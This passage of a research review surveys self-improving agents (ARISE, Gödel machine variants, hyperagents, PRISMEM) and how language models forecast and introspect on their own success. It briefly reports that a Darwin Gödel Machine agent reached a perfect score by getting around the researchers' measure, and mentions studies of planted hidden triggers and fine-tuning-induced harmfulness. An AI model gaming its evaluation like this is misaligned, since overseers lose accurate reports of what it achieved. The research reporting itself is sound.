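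Liu and colleagues ran two small experiments with the task types from Absolute Zero. In one, stronger models wrote problems with more learnable information, and induction problems contained much more of it than deduction or abduction problems. The estimate of learnable information rose and then fell as the observer became larger. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to memorisation by the larger observers.

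The other experiment followed a model through repeated rounds of self-play. Learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems became less varied. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because low learnable information could be a symptom of the decline rather than its cause. A stronger experiment would select problems so that learnable information rose in one version of the loop but not in another, then compare how long each version kept improving.

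They argue for three remedies, which they did not test:

- **Keep the roles in step.** Improvements in the solver should carry over to the proposer and verifier. For example, the improved solver could produce good solutions, and the system could work backwards from these to write new problems.
- **Let capacity grow.** A model of fixed size with a fixed limit on its reasoning will eventually be unable to absorb harder material, so the system should add weights or allow longer reasoning as training continues.
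- **Look for outside information.** The system should use its failures to decide which documents to retrieve, and then write problems that require them.

The last of these is closest to what the piano student does when she looks for a teacher who can help with a particular weakness. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this requires a model to recognise what it doesn't know, which is hard. They also warn that learnable information may not be useful, since data can have plenty of structure that doesn't help with any task people care about. So far, the researchers have measured learnable information from outside the system. Self-inspection would require the system to use the estimate when it writes its next problems.

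### ARISE: changing the practice as weaknesses change

A success rate shows that an agent is failing but not why. An agent repairing a program may fail because it misread the request, edited the wrong file or never ran the tests. In *ARISE*, Feng, Fang and colleagues (2026) use more detailed measurements during training to change both the agents' practice tasks and the criteria for grading them.

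Each criterion comes with a written piece of advice, called a skill. For example, a criterion might require the agent to run the tests after editing a program, and its skill would explain how. Training begins without any criteria and proceeds as follows:

1. The agent attempts tasks, and a judge model checks its actions against every criterion that applies. The agent's reward depends on these results as well as on whether it completed the task.
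2. The system calculates how often the agent meets each criterion. If the rate is low, it adds the skill to the agent's prompt. If the rate stays low, a reflection model rewrites the skill.
3. When the rate is high enough, the system retires the criterion and its skill.
4. The reflection model examines recent attempts for new weaknesses and writes new criteria and skills.
5. The system chooses further tasks by estimating how well the agent performs each of five capabilities, such as debugging, in each type of task.

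If p is the estimated pass rate for a capability in one type of task, its weight in the choice is

p × (1 − p)²

The weight is highest when the agent passes a third of the time, about 16 times as high as at a pass rate of 90%. Sometimes the system instead chooses tasks it has not yet fully evaluated. Like the difficulty rewards, this formula measures current competence, not progress.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, and tested it without the skills in its prompt. They compared their training method with three others. Of those three, OnlineRubrics did best; it also revises its grading criteria.

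| Benchmark | Before training | OnlineRubrics | ARISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench (specialist work in several fields) | 23.4% | 40.2% | 45.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 41.6% | 46.1% | 50.6% |

During training, the system added 36 criteria and retired 21. Early on, it mostly chose tasks that gave practice in carrying out plans and checking results. Later, it included more practice in debugging and efficiency.

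To test whether these changes mattered, Feng and colleagues trained a version that used all 36 criteria throughout training. It did worse on SkillsBench than the full system, although both had the same initial model, training data and training budget. A version that chose tasks by overall success instead of by capability also did worse. These comparisons come close to removing self-inspection alone, and they suggest that continuing to measure which weaknesses remain helps.

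ARISE also took 50 steps to reach the score that training on task results alone reached in 150. The two methods made the same number of attempts per step, but ARISE has to run the judge and reflection models as well, so the saving in computation is smaller than the saving in steps.

The harness takes the measurements and acts on them, while the agent only attempts the tasks. Feng and colleagues supplied the 1,728 training tasks and the checks for success, and set the task categories, the five capabilities and the pass rates at which skills appear and criteria are retired. ARISE can write a new criterion when it finds a new weakness, but it can't write a new task, so the agent gets no practice on a weakness that none of the 1,728 tasks covers.

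## Programs that rewrite themselves

ARISE changes what its agents practise but not the program Feng and colleagues wrote. AERA changes its own program in a limited way when it compiles a familiar skill into code that does the same job faster. Other systems change what their code does, including the code they learn with. A bad edit to the learning code can make a system worse at further edits, so the system needs a way to tell whether an edit helped.

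### The success-story algorithm

Schmidhuber has worked since 1994 on learners whose policy, the program that selects their actions, includes actions that change the policy. *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies* (1997) points out that if the learning procedure is part of the policy, the learner can also modify the way it modifies itself. The success-story algorithm decides which of these changes survive:

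1. When the policy changes, the learner saves the time, its total reward so far and the information it needs to restore the old policy.
2. From time to time, it calculates its reward per step over its whole life and since each change.
3. If the rate since the latest change is no higher than the rate since the change before it, the learner undoes the latest change. It then checks the next one in the same way, and compares the oldest change with its whole life.

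Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let v<sub>1</sub>, v<sub>2</sub> and so on be the times of the surviving changes. In the form given by Schmidhuber (2017), the condition is

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(v<sub>1</sub>)]/(t − v<sub>1</sub>) < [R(t) − R(v<sub>2</sub>)]/(t − v<sub>2</sub>) < …

Suppose a learner collects 100 units of reward in its first 1,000 steps. It changes its policy and collects 80 in the next 500 steps, then makes a second change and collects 40 in the 500 steps after that.

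| Period | Reward | Steps | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole life | 220 | 2,000 | 0.11 |
| Since the first change | 120 | 1,000 | 0.12 |
| Since the second change | 40 | 500 | 0.08 |

The learner undoes the second change because its rate, 0.08, is lower than the first change's 0.12. It keeps the first because 0.12 is higher than 0.11. Before the second change, the first had a rate of 0.16 (80 in 500 steps). The algorithm counts everything that happens after a change, so later improvements that the change made possible raise its rate, and later mistakes lower it.

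The measure also counts time spent on learning, so it combines learning with one kind of resource use. If the learner had also spent 300 steps working out the second change without earning anything, the rate since the first change would be 120/1,300, or 0.092. That is below the lifetime rate of 220/2,300, or 0.096, so the learner would undo the first change as well.

The learner keeps these records itself, and its policy can decide when to run the check. But people wrote the rule for undoing changes, and the learner can't alter it. Schmidhuber's *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* describes an agent that can undo any earlier change at any point in its life. The agent has only one history to judge from, however, so a bad change may survive for a long time if the agent's surroundings become easier just after it.

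In a 1997 experiment, two self-modifying agents had to deal with two keys and two doors to reach one corner of their world. The first to arrive got 5 units of reward and the other got 3. The time they needed fell from 300,000 steps per trial to 5,000, but these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from undoing bad changes.

### The Gödel machine's demand for proof

The success-story algorithm tries a change first and judges it later. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003 and named after the logician Kurt Gödel, changes its code only after it has proved that the change will help. It may rewrite any of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* gives a typical measure of benefit:

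utility = expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life

A proof would protect the machine from changes that only seem to help, but it would have to cover everything that affects future reward. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool sounds useful, but one designed for a different setup might confuse the agent. Proving that the tool helps would require knowing how a language model with billions of weights will use it on unseen tasks. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the system.

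Self-rewriting would also have limits even with a proof. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) shows that if a self-improving system has a fixed set of outside resources, such as a language model and test feedback, a fixed program with the same resources can simulate it. Rewriting may help a system find a better method sooner, but it doesn't extend what the system could compute in principle.

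### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing. It starts with a single coding agent, a simple harness around a language model. The harness has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. The agent can edit its harness but not the model's weights, and Zhang and colleagues left the retraining of the model to future work. Each round proceeds as follows:

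1. The system picks a parent from its archive, which contains every agent so far that can still edit code.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and its log from a failed task, then proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this improvement in a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent, its child.
4. The system tests the child on ten programming tasks. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive. Promising agents take more tests, up to 200 tasks in all.

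The choice of parent depends on each agent's score, from 0 to 1, and on how many working children it already has:

weight = 1/(1 + e<sup>−10 × (score − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

An agent with a score of 0.5 and four working children has a weight of 0.10. One with a score of 0.3 and no children has a weight of 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick it. Agents with mediocre scores can therefore still be picked and produce better ones.

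Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in real software projects, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. A leading open-source agent designed by people solved 51.0% of the same tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file, and had begun to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

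The researchers then removed parts of the system. The Polyglot scores below come from the smaller set of tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

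The archive mattered most. Without it, the system had to build on its latest working agent even if the last edit had made that agent worse. Self-modification also added about ten points on each benchmark, compared with having the starting agent make all the edits. The agents also seem to have become better editors. In the full SWE-bench run, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made all the edits. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the roughly ten-point gap there is probably not just luck.

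These versions had unequal budgets, however. The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the run with a fixed editor and the run without an archive cost about $10,000 each. Some of the difference in results might disappear if the cheaper versions ran for more rounds on the same budget as the full run. The rule for choosing parents also does not include cost, so an expensive agent is as likely to be chosen as a cheap one with the same score and number of children. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes a system that tries to improve its cost and speed as well as its benchmark score.

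The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of self-inspection. The version with a fixed editor still measures its agents and uses their scores to choose parents. The version without an archive can't choose parents by score, but it also can't return to earlier agents. A more direct test would keep the archive and the self-editing but choose parents at random.

The improvements transferred to a newer model much better on SWE-bench than on Polyglot. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the original model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent from the SWE-bench run solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the improved agent scored 36.8% with the new model and the starting agent 35.6%. The changes made during the Polyglot run may therefore have mainly suited the model used in that run.

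In a separate experiment, one agent achieved a perfect score by getting around the researchers' measure instead of solving the problem.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours agents with high scores, on the assumption that they will produce better descendants. But the line that led to its best agent on SWE-bench includes two agents that scored lower than their parents. If the system had kept only improvements, that line would have ended before it produced the best agent.

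*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), from a group at KAUST in Saudi Arabia that includes Schmidhuber, identifies a general mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement. One agent may solve many tasks but have code that is hard to improve, while another scores lower at first but has a new tool that its descendants can build on.

The group's remedy is to judge an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The estimate pools their results:

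estimated potential = tasks solved by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade

Suppose two agents each have two descendants, and every agent attempts 60 tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the agent itself | 30 | 24 |
| Solved by its first descendant | 18 | 33 |
| Solved by its second descendant | 12 | 36 |
| Agent's own success rate | 50% | 40% |
| Success rate of the whole clade | 33% | 52% |

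A system that looked only at present scores would prefer A. The clade's results favour B, because B's descendants improved while A's got worse.

An estimate from a few tasks is less certain than one from hundreds. The system accounts for this with Thompson sampling, a standard method for making choices under uncertainty (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026). For each clade, it uses the results so far to calculate a Beta distribution, which describes the range of plausible success rates. It then draws a random number from each distribution and expands the agent with the highest number. A clade with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes gets a high number and another chance. As results accumulate, the range narrows and the system chooses more consistently.

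The group also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to every agent's true potential could behave like Schmidhuber's earlier Gödel machine. The actual system can only estimate that potential. A new agent has no descendants, so the first estimate has to come from its own score, which the group found unreliable.

The clade estimate resembles the success-story algorithm in that both judge a change by what happens later. The success-story algorithm follows a single learner through time and can only go back to an earlier version, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine keeps many versions and can return to any of them, but has to use compute to test them all.

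A system can reduce testing by getting a quicker assessment first. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes a later system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent assesses work on each Polyglot task before the full benchmark test. The reviewer evolves together with the coding agent, so the system can also improve how it measures its work, although a higher mark from a changed reviewer doesn't necessarily mean that the work is better.

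### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions that o1 follows when it decides what an agent should improve. These instructions are designed for programming, and the agents can't edit them. The system also benefits because an agent that gets better at programming, unlike one that gets better at writing poetry, will probably get better at editing its own code.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues removed the fixed instructions and let agents edit the improvement procedure as well. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites both parts. The first meta agent receives an open-ended instruction, the location of earlier test results, and the number of rounds left.

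The researchers ran hyperagents for 100 rounds on two tasks at once, predicting whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper and writing reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's behaviour during reinforcement learning. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward. In the held-out test, they had to write a reward that would make a simulated four-legged robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median test scores from five runs.

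| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Starting meta agent makes all the edits | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Letting the meta agent change clearly helped, but the paper-review scores overstate the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of what hyperagents learned was how to submit an answer. Their lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that hyperagents don't need to be adapted by hand.

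One of the hyperagents that added performance tracking wrote a program that saved each generation's score and calculated

trend = average of the latest five scores − average of the five before them

This trend is a form of learning progress, measured across successive versions of the agent. If the latest five scores average 0.61 and the previous five average 0.55, the trend is 0.06.

Hyperagents also kept notes on why scores had changed. In one run, a hyperagent noted that generation 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but was too harsh, while generation 64 was almost as accurate and better balanced. Generation 66 accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy dropped to 52%. The meta agent concluded that an earlier correction had gone too far and wrote stricter criteria for rejection. In another case, a hyperagent found that it was accepting 99% of papers, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 63% after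 it corrected this.

Some agents took their remaining budget into account. One instructed itself to consider fundamental changes when more than five rounds remained and to make only cautious ones in the last two. Rounds are a rough measure of resource use because an agent can call the language model many times in one round and only a few in the next.

Nobody had asked for these features. The language model had presumably seen a lot of performance-tracking code in training, but the agents themselves decided that such records would be useful and wrote programs that used them.

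#### Did the tracking transfer to other tasks?

Zhang and colleagues next gave hyperagents a task they had never practised, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems. From each earlier run, they picked the hyperagent whose descendants had improved most over it, giving less weight to more distant descendants. They then kept its meta agent fixed and gave it 50 rounds to produce better graders.

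| What the researchers transferred | Median gain in test score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

The improvement procedure therefore transferred and accounted for almost all of the benefit. It included tracking and memory along with everything else the meta agent had learned to do, so the share of the benefit due to tracking is unknown.

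The transferred procedure seems to have helped the agents early on more than in the long run. In a longer test, hyperagents could keep rewriting their meta agents for 200 rounds. Those that started with the transferred program reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues compared versions by number of rounds, without matching the amount of computation. A run of 100 rounds on the first two tasks used about 84 million tokens. They found that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tasks and tests stayed the same.

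#### Changing the search itself

In the main experiments, hyperagents could edit their improvement procedure but not the tests, the language model, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents. In a smaller experiment, the researchers also let them edit the rule for choosing parents, which was initially random. In every run, the agents soon replaced it with a rule that added a bonus to the scores of agents with few children. In several runs, they also added a check that increased exploration when scores stopped varying.

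The median test score, averaged over paper review and robot rewards, was 0.428 when parents were chosen at random throughout, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. This comparison is close to the test missing for the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the random version keeps the archive and self-editing but chooses parents without using scores. The order of the results suggests that using scores helps, but with five runs of each version, none of the differences was statistically significant.

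### Choosing which memory ability to improve

The systems above mostly judge an agent by its overall score, which can hide a useful change. An edit might help an agent remember dates but make it worse at remembering preferences, leaving the overall score unchanged. In *Capability-Driven Self-Evolution of Agent Memory*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the edits made by two earlier systems for improving agents' memory. Of the edits that didn't raise the overall score, 80.5% still improved at least one ability. Some of these gains are probably noise, since one of several scores will often rise by chance, but others may have been worth keeping.

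Their system, PRISMEM, improves a memory program, the code that stores information from an agent's past conversations and finds it again when needed. It measures five abilities:

- retrieving facts
- keeping track of time and changes
- applying the user's preferences
- combining information from several conversations
- recognising when the evidence is missing or contradictory

After five rounds of general improvement, PRISMEM chooses one ability at a time to improve. It starts from the program that performs best on that ability, even if another program has a higher overall score. A language model analyses a few of this program's failures and revises the code. At the end, the system merges the strengths of the specialised programs into a single program.

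The choice of ability depends on how weak it is, whether it seems to hold back another ability and how often the system has already worked on it:

priority = (error on its own tasks + greatest pressure on another ability) / (1 + times chosen before)

PRISMEM estimates the pressure from tasks that mainly test one ability but also require a second. Suppose 40% of the tasks about combining conversations also require keeping track of time, but those tasks account for 70% of the total error on combining conversations. The excess of 30 percentage points suggests that poor time tracking is part of the problem. If the average error on combining conversations is 0.5, the pressure is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

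Suppose time tracking has an error of 0.35 on its own tasks, and PRISMEM has chosen it once before. Its priority is (0.35 + 0.15)/2 = 0.25. Retrieving facts has an error of 0.30 and puts no pressure on other abilities, but PRISMEM has never chosen it, so its priority is 0.30. PRISMEM would work on retrieving facts next, although time tracking is the greater weakness.

This is self-inspection by the harness, which uses measured weaknesses to choose what to improve. But like the difficulty rewards in self-play, the formula doesn't measure learning progress. It lowers an ability's priority each time the system works on it, whether or not the work helped. An ability that is improving quickly therefore loses priority just as a stuck one does, except that the improving ability's error also falls. People also chose the five abilities, so PRISMEM could not identify a sixth that needed measuring.

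Chen and colleagues developed the programs on shorter conversation histories and tested them on histories of about a million tokens. PRISMEM beat the strongest competing method by 10.54 percentage points on the BEAM-1M benchmark and by 7.83 on LongMemEval-M. These gains come from the whole method, which also has its own ways of selecting failures and merging programs, so they don't show how much the choice of ability contributed.

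## Language models predicting their own success

PRISMEM and the Darwin Gödel Machine measure what a program can do by running it on tasks, and each test takes time and money. A language model that could predict which tasks it would fail could skip some of this testing and go straight to practising what it does badly. Researchers test this ability by asking a model to estimate its chance of success before it tries a task, then comparing the estimate with the result.

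In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced a measure, P(IK), short for "probability that I know", and tested whether models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extended the idea from recalling facts to long tasks, such as fixing a bug through a series of edits.

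### Calibration and discrimination

A model's forecasts are calibrated if its success rate matches the probabilities it gives. For example, it should succeed at about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. Its forecasts discriminate if they are higher for the tasks it completes than for the tasks it fails. Liu and colleagues call this metacognitive sensitivity in their survey.

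A model can have one property without the other. Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get four right.

| | Forecast for the 4 it gets right | Forecast for the 6 it gets wrong | Average forecast | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Model B | 90% | 80% | 84% | 40% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help identify which questions it will get wrong. Model B is badly overconfident, but every success has a higher forecast than every failure. Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. AUROC is 0.5 for Model A and 1 for Model B.

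A system that chooses what to practise mainly needs good discrimination. Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination, because an engineer who knows that Model B is overconfident can scale down all its forecasts.

Kaddour and colleagues measured both properties on 100 difficult programming tasks. One agent wrote a change to the code, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the change was correct. The second agent could read the code but not run it. It made one estimate before any work began and another after seeing the finished change.

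| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were far too confident, and they were only slightly better than chance at telling their successes from their failures. Seeing the finished work seemed to make them worse at this, perhaps because a plausible-looking change raises confidence, but with only 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance.

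Kaddour and colleagues also told the second agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this reduced the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30. A standard statistical rescaling of the original forecasts reduced it to 0.01. Neither method improved how well the model's estimates distinguished its successes from its failures.

Newer models are still overconfident. In *OWE-Bench* (November 2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, each model read the log of its own finished run and forecast its score on hidden tests. Every model's average forecast was 13 to 40 percentage points too high.

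### Training models to forecast their accuracy

Training can improve these forecasts a great deal, but a better forecast can rest on different kinds of information. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what models learn from such training. They used ten small models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so success on the science and medicine questions depended mostly on knowing the answer. The procedure, which resembles the training of MAGELLAN's competence estimator, runs as follows:

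1. The original model reads a question, and the researchers record the probability it gives to the correct option. This is its accuracy on that question.
2. The researchers copy the model and add a small set of trainable weights and a probe, a simple formula that turns the copy's internal activity into a number between 0 and 1.
3. The copy reads the question without answering it. Training adjusts the new weights until the probe's number is close to the original model's accuracy.
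4. The researchers test the copy on topics it has not seen. For example, copies that trained on law, physics and nine other subjects had to forecast accuracy in history, philosophy and computer science.

Before training, the researchers asked each model to write down its chance of being right. These estimates were almost unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match. After training, the correlation on unseen topics was 0.73. Some of this rise may come from the switch from a written percentage to a probe. Training a probe without changing the model would have shown how much of the information was there from the start.

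Yax and colleagues then compared the forecasts with a second quantity, the model's consistency, which is high when it strongly favours one option. In symbols,

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's answer, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The table shows three possible answers to a question with four options.

| Probability of the correct option | Probabilities of the other three | Accuracy | Consistency |
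|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

In the last row the model is confidently wrong, so its consistency is high although its accuracy is almost zero.

Training rewarded the models only for forecasting their accuracy correctly, but on many topics their forecasts followed their consistency more closely. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts on unseen medical topics had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, its forecasts followed accuracy more closely (0.99, compared with 0.84 for consistency), probably because the test was very similar to the training questions. When models trained on arithmetic forecast their accuracy in science and medicine, their forecasts again followed consistency more closely. In general, the less a question resembled the training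 questions, the more closely the forecast followed consistency.

Yax and colleagues describe these as two forms of metacognition. In the first-person form, the model uses a property of its own internal state, much as the piano student might notice feeling unsure of a passage. In the third-person form, the model has learned how well it usually does on a topic, as her teacher could learn by listening to her play. The first-person form appeared early in training and carried over to distant topics, while the third-person form developed later and worked only on questions similar to those used in training.

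Consistency, the signal that carries over, misses confident mistakes. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B never forecast less than a 25% chance of success, the level of a blind guess, although on many questions it reliably chose the same wrong option. R-Zero has a similar weakness, because it treats the most common answer as correct. A learner that relied on consistency to choose what to practice would skip the mistakes it makes every time. A record of past results would reveal those mistakes, but only on topics where somebody has already checked the learner's answers.

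Consistency is easy to calculate from a model's final output, so a probe at the end of the network might have calculated it from that output. To test this, Yax and colleagues repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. The average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, and the close match with accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared, but the forecasts still followed consistency. The model therefore seems to carry information about its own consistency well before it produces an answer. The study covers only small models and questions they answer without reasoning, so larger models that reason at length may behave differently.

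### Would a different prompt change the answer?

A model can also try to predict other things about its own behaviour, such as whether a change to its prompt would change its answer. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) built a benchmark with nine kinds of question like this and tested 18 models. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a school mathematics problem. When the researchers added a short misleading statement to the prompt, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine trials out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did in all ten. When asked whether the statement would change the answer, both models predicted that it wouldn't.

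A raw score can be misleading here. If a model changes its answer only 5% of the time, it can score 95% by always predicting "no change". Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy that knows the model's overall habits but nothing about the particular question:

skill = model's score − dummy's score

A skill of zero means the model does no better than the dummy. The best of the 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147. The maximum skill is 1 in theory but lower in practice, since a model can gain at most 0.05 on a task where the dummy scores 0.95.

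Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train three smaller models on such questions from about 100 other datasets. They rewarded predictions that matched the model's actual behaviour.

| Model | Skill on all nine tasks, before | After | Skill on the prompt-change question, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | 0.092 | −0.107 | −0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.120 | −0.068 | −0.089 |
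| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 | 0.127 | 0.082 | −0.027 |

Average skill rose for all three models, but none ended up better than the dummy at predicting whether a changed prompt would change its answer. GPT-OSS-20B had been better than the dummy at first.

Almost all the skill after training comes from two of the nine tasks. In one, the model predicts its full output, and in the other, it writes an edit that would change its answer. The dummy baseline scores zero on both, so any success counts as skill. On the other seven tasks, including forecasts of the model's own accuracy, the trained models' average skill is very close to zero.

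Part of the improvement also came from formatting, because the benchmark gives no credit for an answer that a program can't read. Zeng and colleagues estimate that better predictions account for 88% of the rise in Qwen3-8B's raw scores, but only 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and 38% for GPT-OSS-20B. The rest came from giving more answers in a readable form. The experiment shows that training can raise the total score, but gives little reason to think these models came to understand their own behaviour much better.

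### Inside information or cues in the question

A model may forecast its own success well without using any information about its internal workings. For example, a question about an obscure enzyme is hard for most models, and another model could predict that from the wording. To test whether a model uses more than such clues, researchers train it and a second model on the same record of the first model's results. If the first model then forecasts its own results better than the second does, it probably has some information that the second lacks.

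Most of these comparisons find no reliable advantage for self-prediction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict both their own behaviour and each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested five models as forecasters on five target models, without training, and found that models weren't consistently better at judging their own answers.

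*Masked by Consensus* (2026) applied the same control to probes. A probe on a model's own internal activity predicted whether the model would be right. In mathematics, though, a probe on another model's activity did just as well, as did one on an embedding model, which only turns the question's text into numbers. On factual questions, a model's own activity gave at most a small advantage. However, the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so testing on a full set of questions could miss some private knowledge a model has about its own success.

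Zeng and colleagues found mixed results. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour better than Llama did. But Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, with a skill of 0.129 against 0.067 for Qwen's behaviour and 0.125 against 0.085 for GPT-OSS's. A difference in general ability can therefore outweigh any advantage a model has in predicting itself.

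The clearest evidence that models have inside information about themselves comes from their explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how much a model's explanation of an answer helps predict its behaviour elsewhere. The study then replaced the explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations improved predictions more in every model family, even when the replacement came from a stronger model. Some models may have benefited from seeing their own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 family, which doesn't write out reasoning first.

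Introspection experiments test more directly whether models have inside information about themselves. In some, researchers alter a model's internal activity and check whether its reports about itself change to match. Kaddour and colleagues cite one study, Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), as evidence of limited but functional awareness of internal states. But *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) found that models noticed tampering with their own written reasoning about as well as they noticed tampering with another model's. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, models did no better than chance at judging how much randomness had gone into a piece of their own text.

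Self-inspection doesn't require privileged access, so the dispute mainly affects which model should make the forecasts. If other models forecast just as well, a harness could use a cheaper one.

### Can a model tell that training has changed it?

To manage its own learning, a model would need to identify what it can do now, detect what training has changed, and ideally predict what more training would do.

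There is some evidence that models can describe changes in their behaviour. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) summarises three studies. Betley and colleagues found that models could accurately describe behaviour that fine-tuning had given them. Vaugrante and colleagues found that models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning rated themselves as more harmful, and that their ratings shifted again when further training corrected the problem. Shen and colleagues trained models to state the hidden trigger for a behaviour planted in them. All three studies concern how a model tends to behave, rather than whether it can notice an improvement in a skill such as algebra. The Yax results suggest that noticing such an improvement would be hard without checked answers, because a model can be equally consistent before and after it learns the right answer.

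Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) measured this for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements. Every trained model predicted its own tendency far better than before, but the tendency had also shifted. Researchers therefore need to measure the behaviour again after training, because a model's predictions may match only its behaviour before training. Zeng and colleagues tried updating the correct answers during training to keep up with such changes, but this didn't help, probably because their training changed the models' behaviour very little.

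Forecasting the benefit of future training is even harder. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a related ability with records of 682 real training runs. A language model was given the settings, a description, some of the code and the first 20% of a run, and forecast the rest. A score of 0 meant the forecast was no better than repeating the last observed value, and 1 meant it was perfect.

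| Type of curve | Best language model | Best method that only extends the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Error during pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reward during reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |

The advantage on reward curves was large, and about a third of it came from reading about the experiment. Examples of related runs reduced the error on the smoother curves by 39%. But no method could reliably predict which runs would fail.

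These were other models' training runs, so the forecasters were well-informed outsiders. Zhao and colleagues also had forecasts made for individual research agents' progress, but these were no better than repeating the agent's latest score. In a direct test of self-prediction, researchers would ask a model how many more problems it expects to solve after a particular round of fine-tuning, carry out the fine-tuning, and count how many more it solves. To show that the model knew something special about itself, they would also need to compare its forecast with one that an outside model made from the same records.

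### Agents that act on their forecasts

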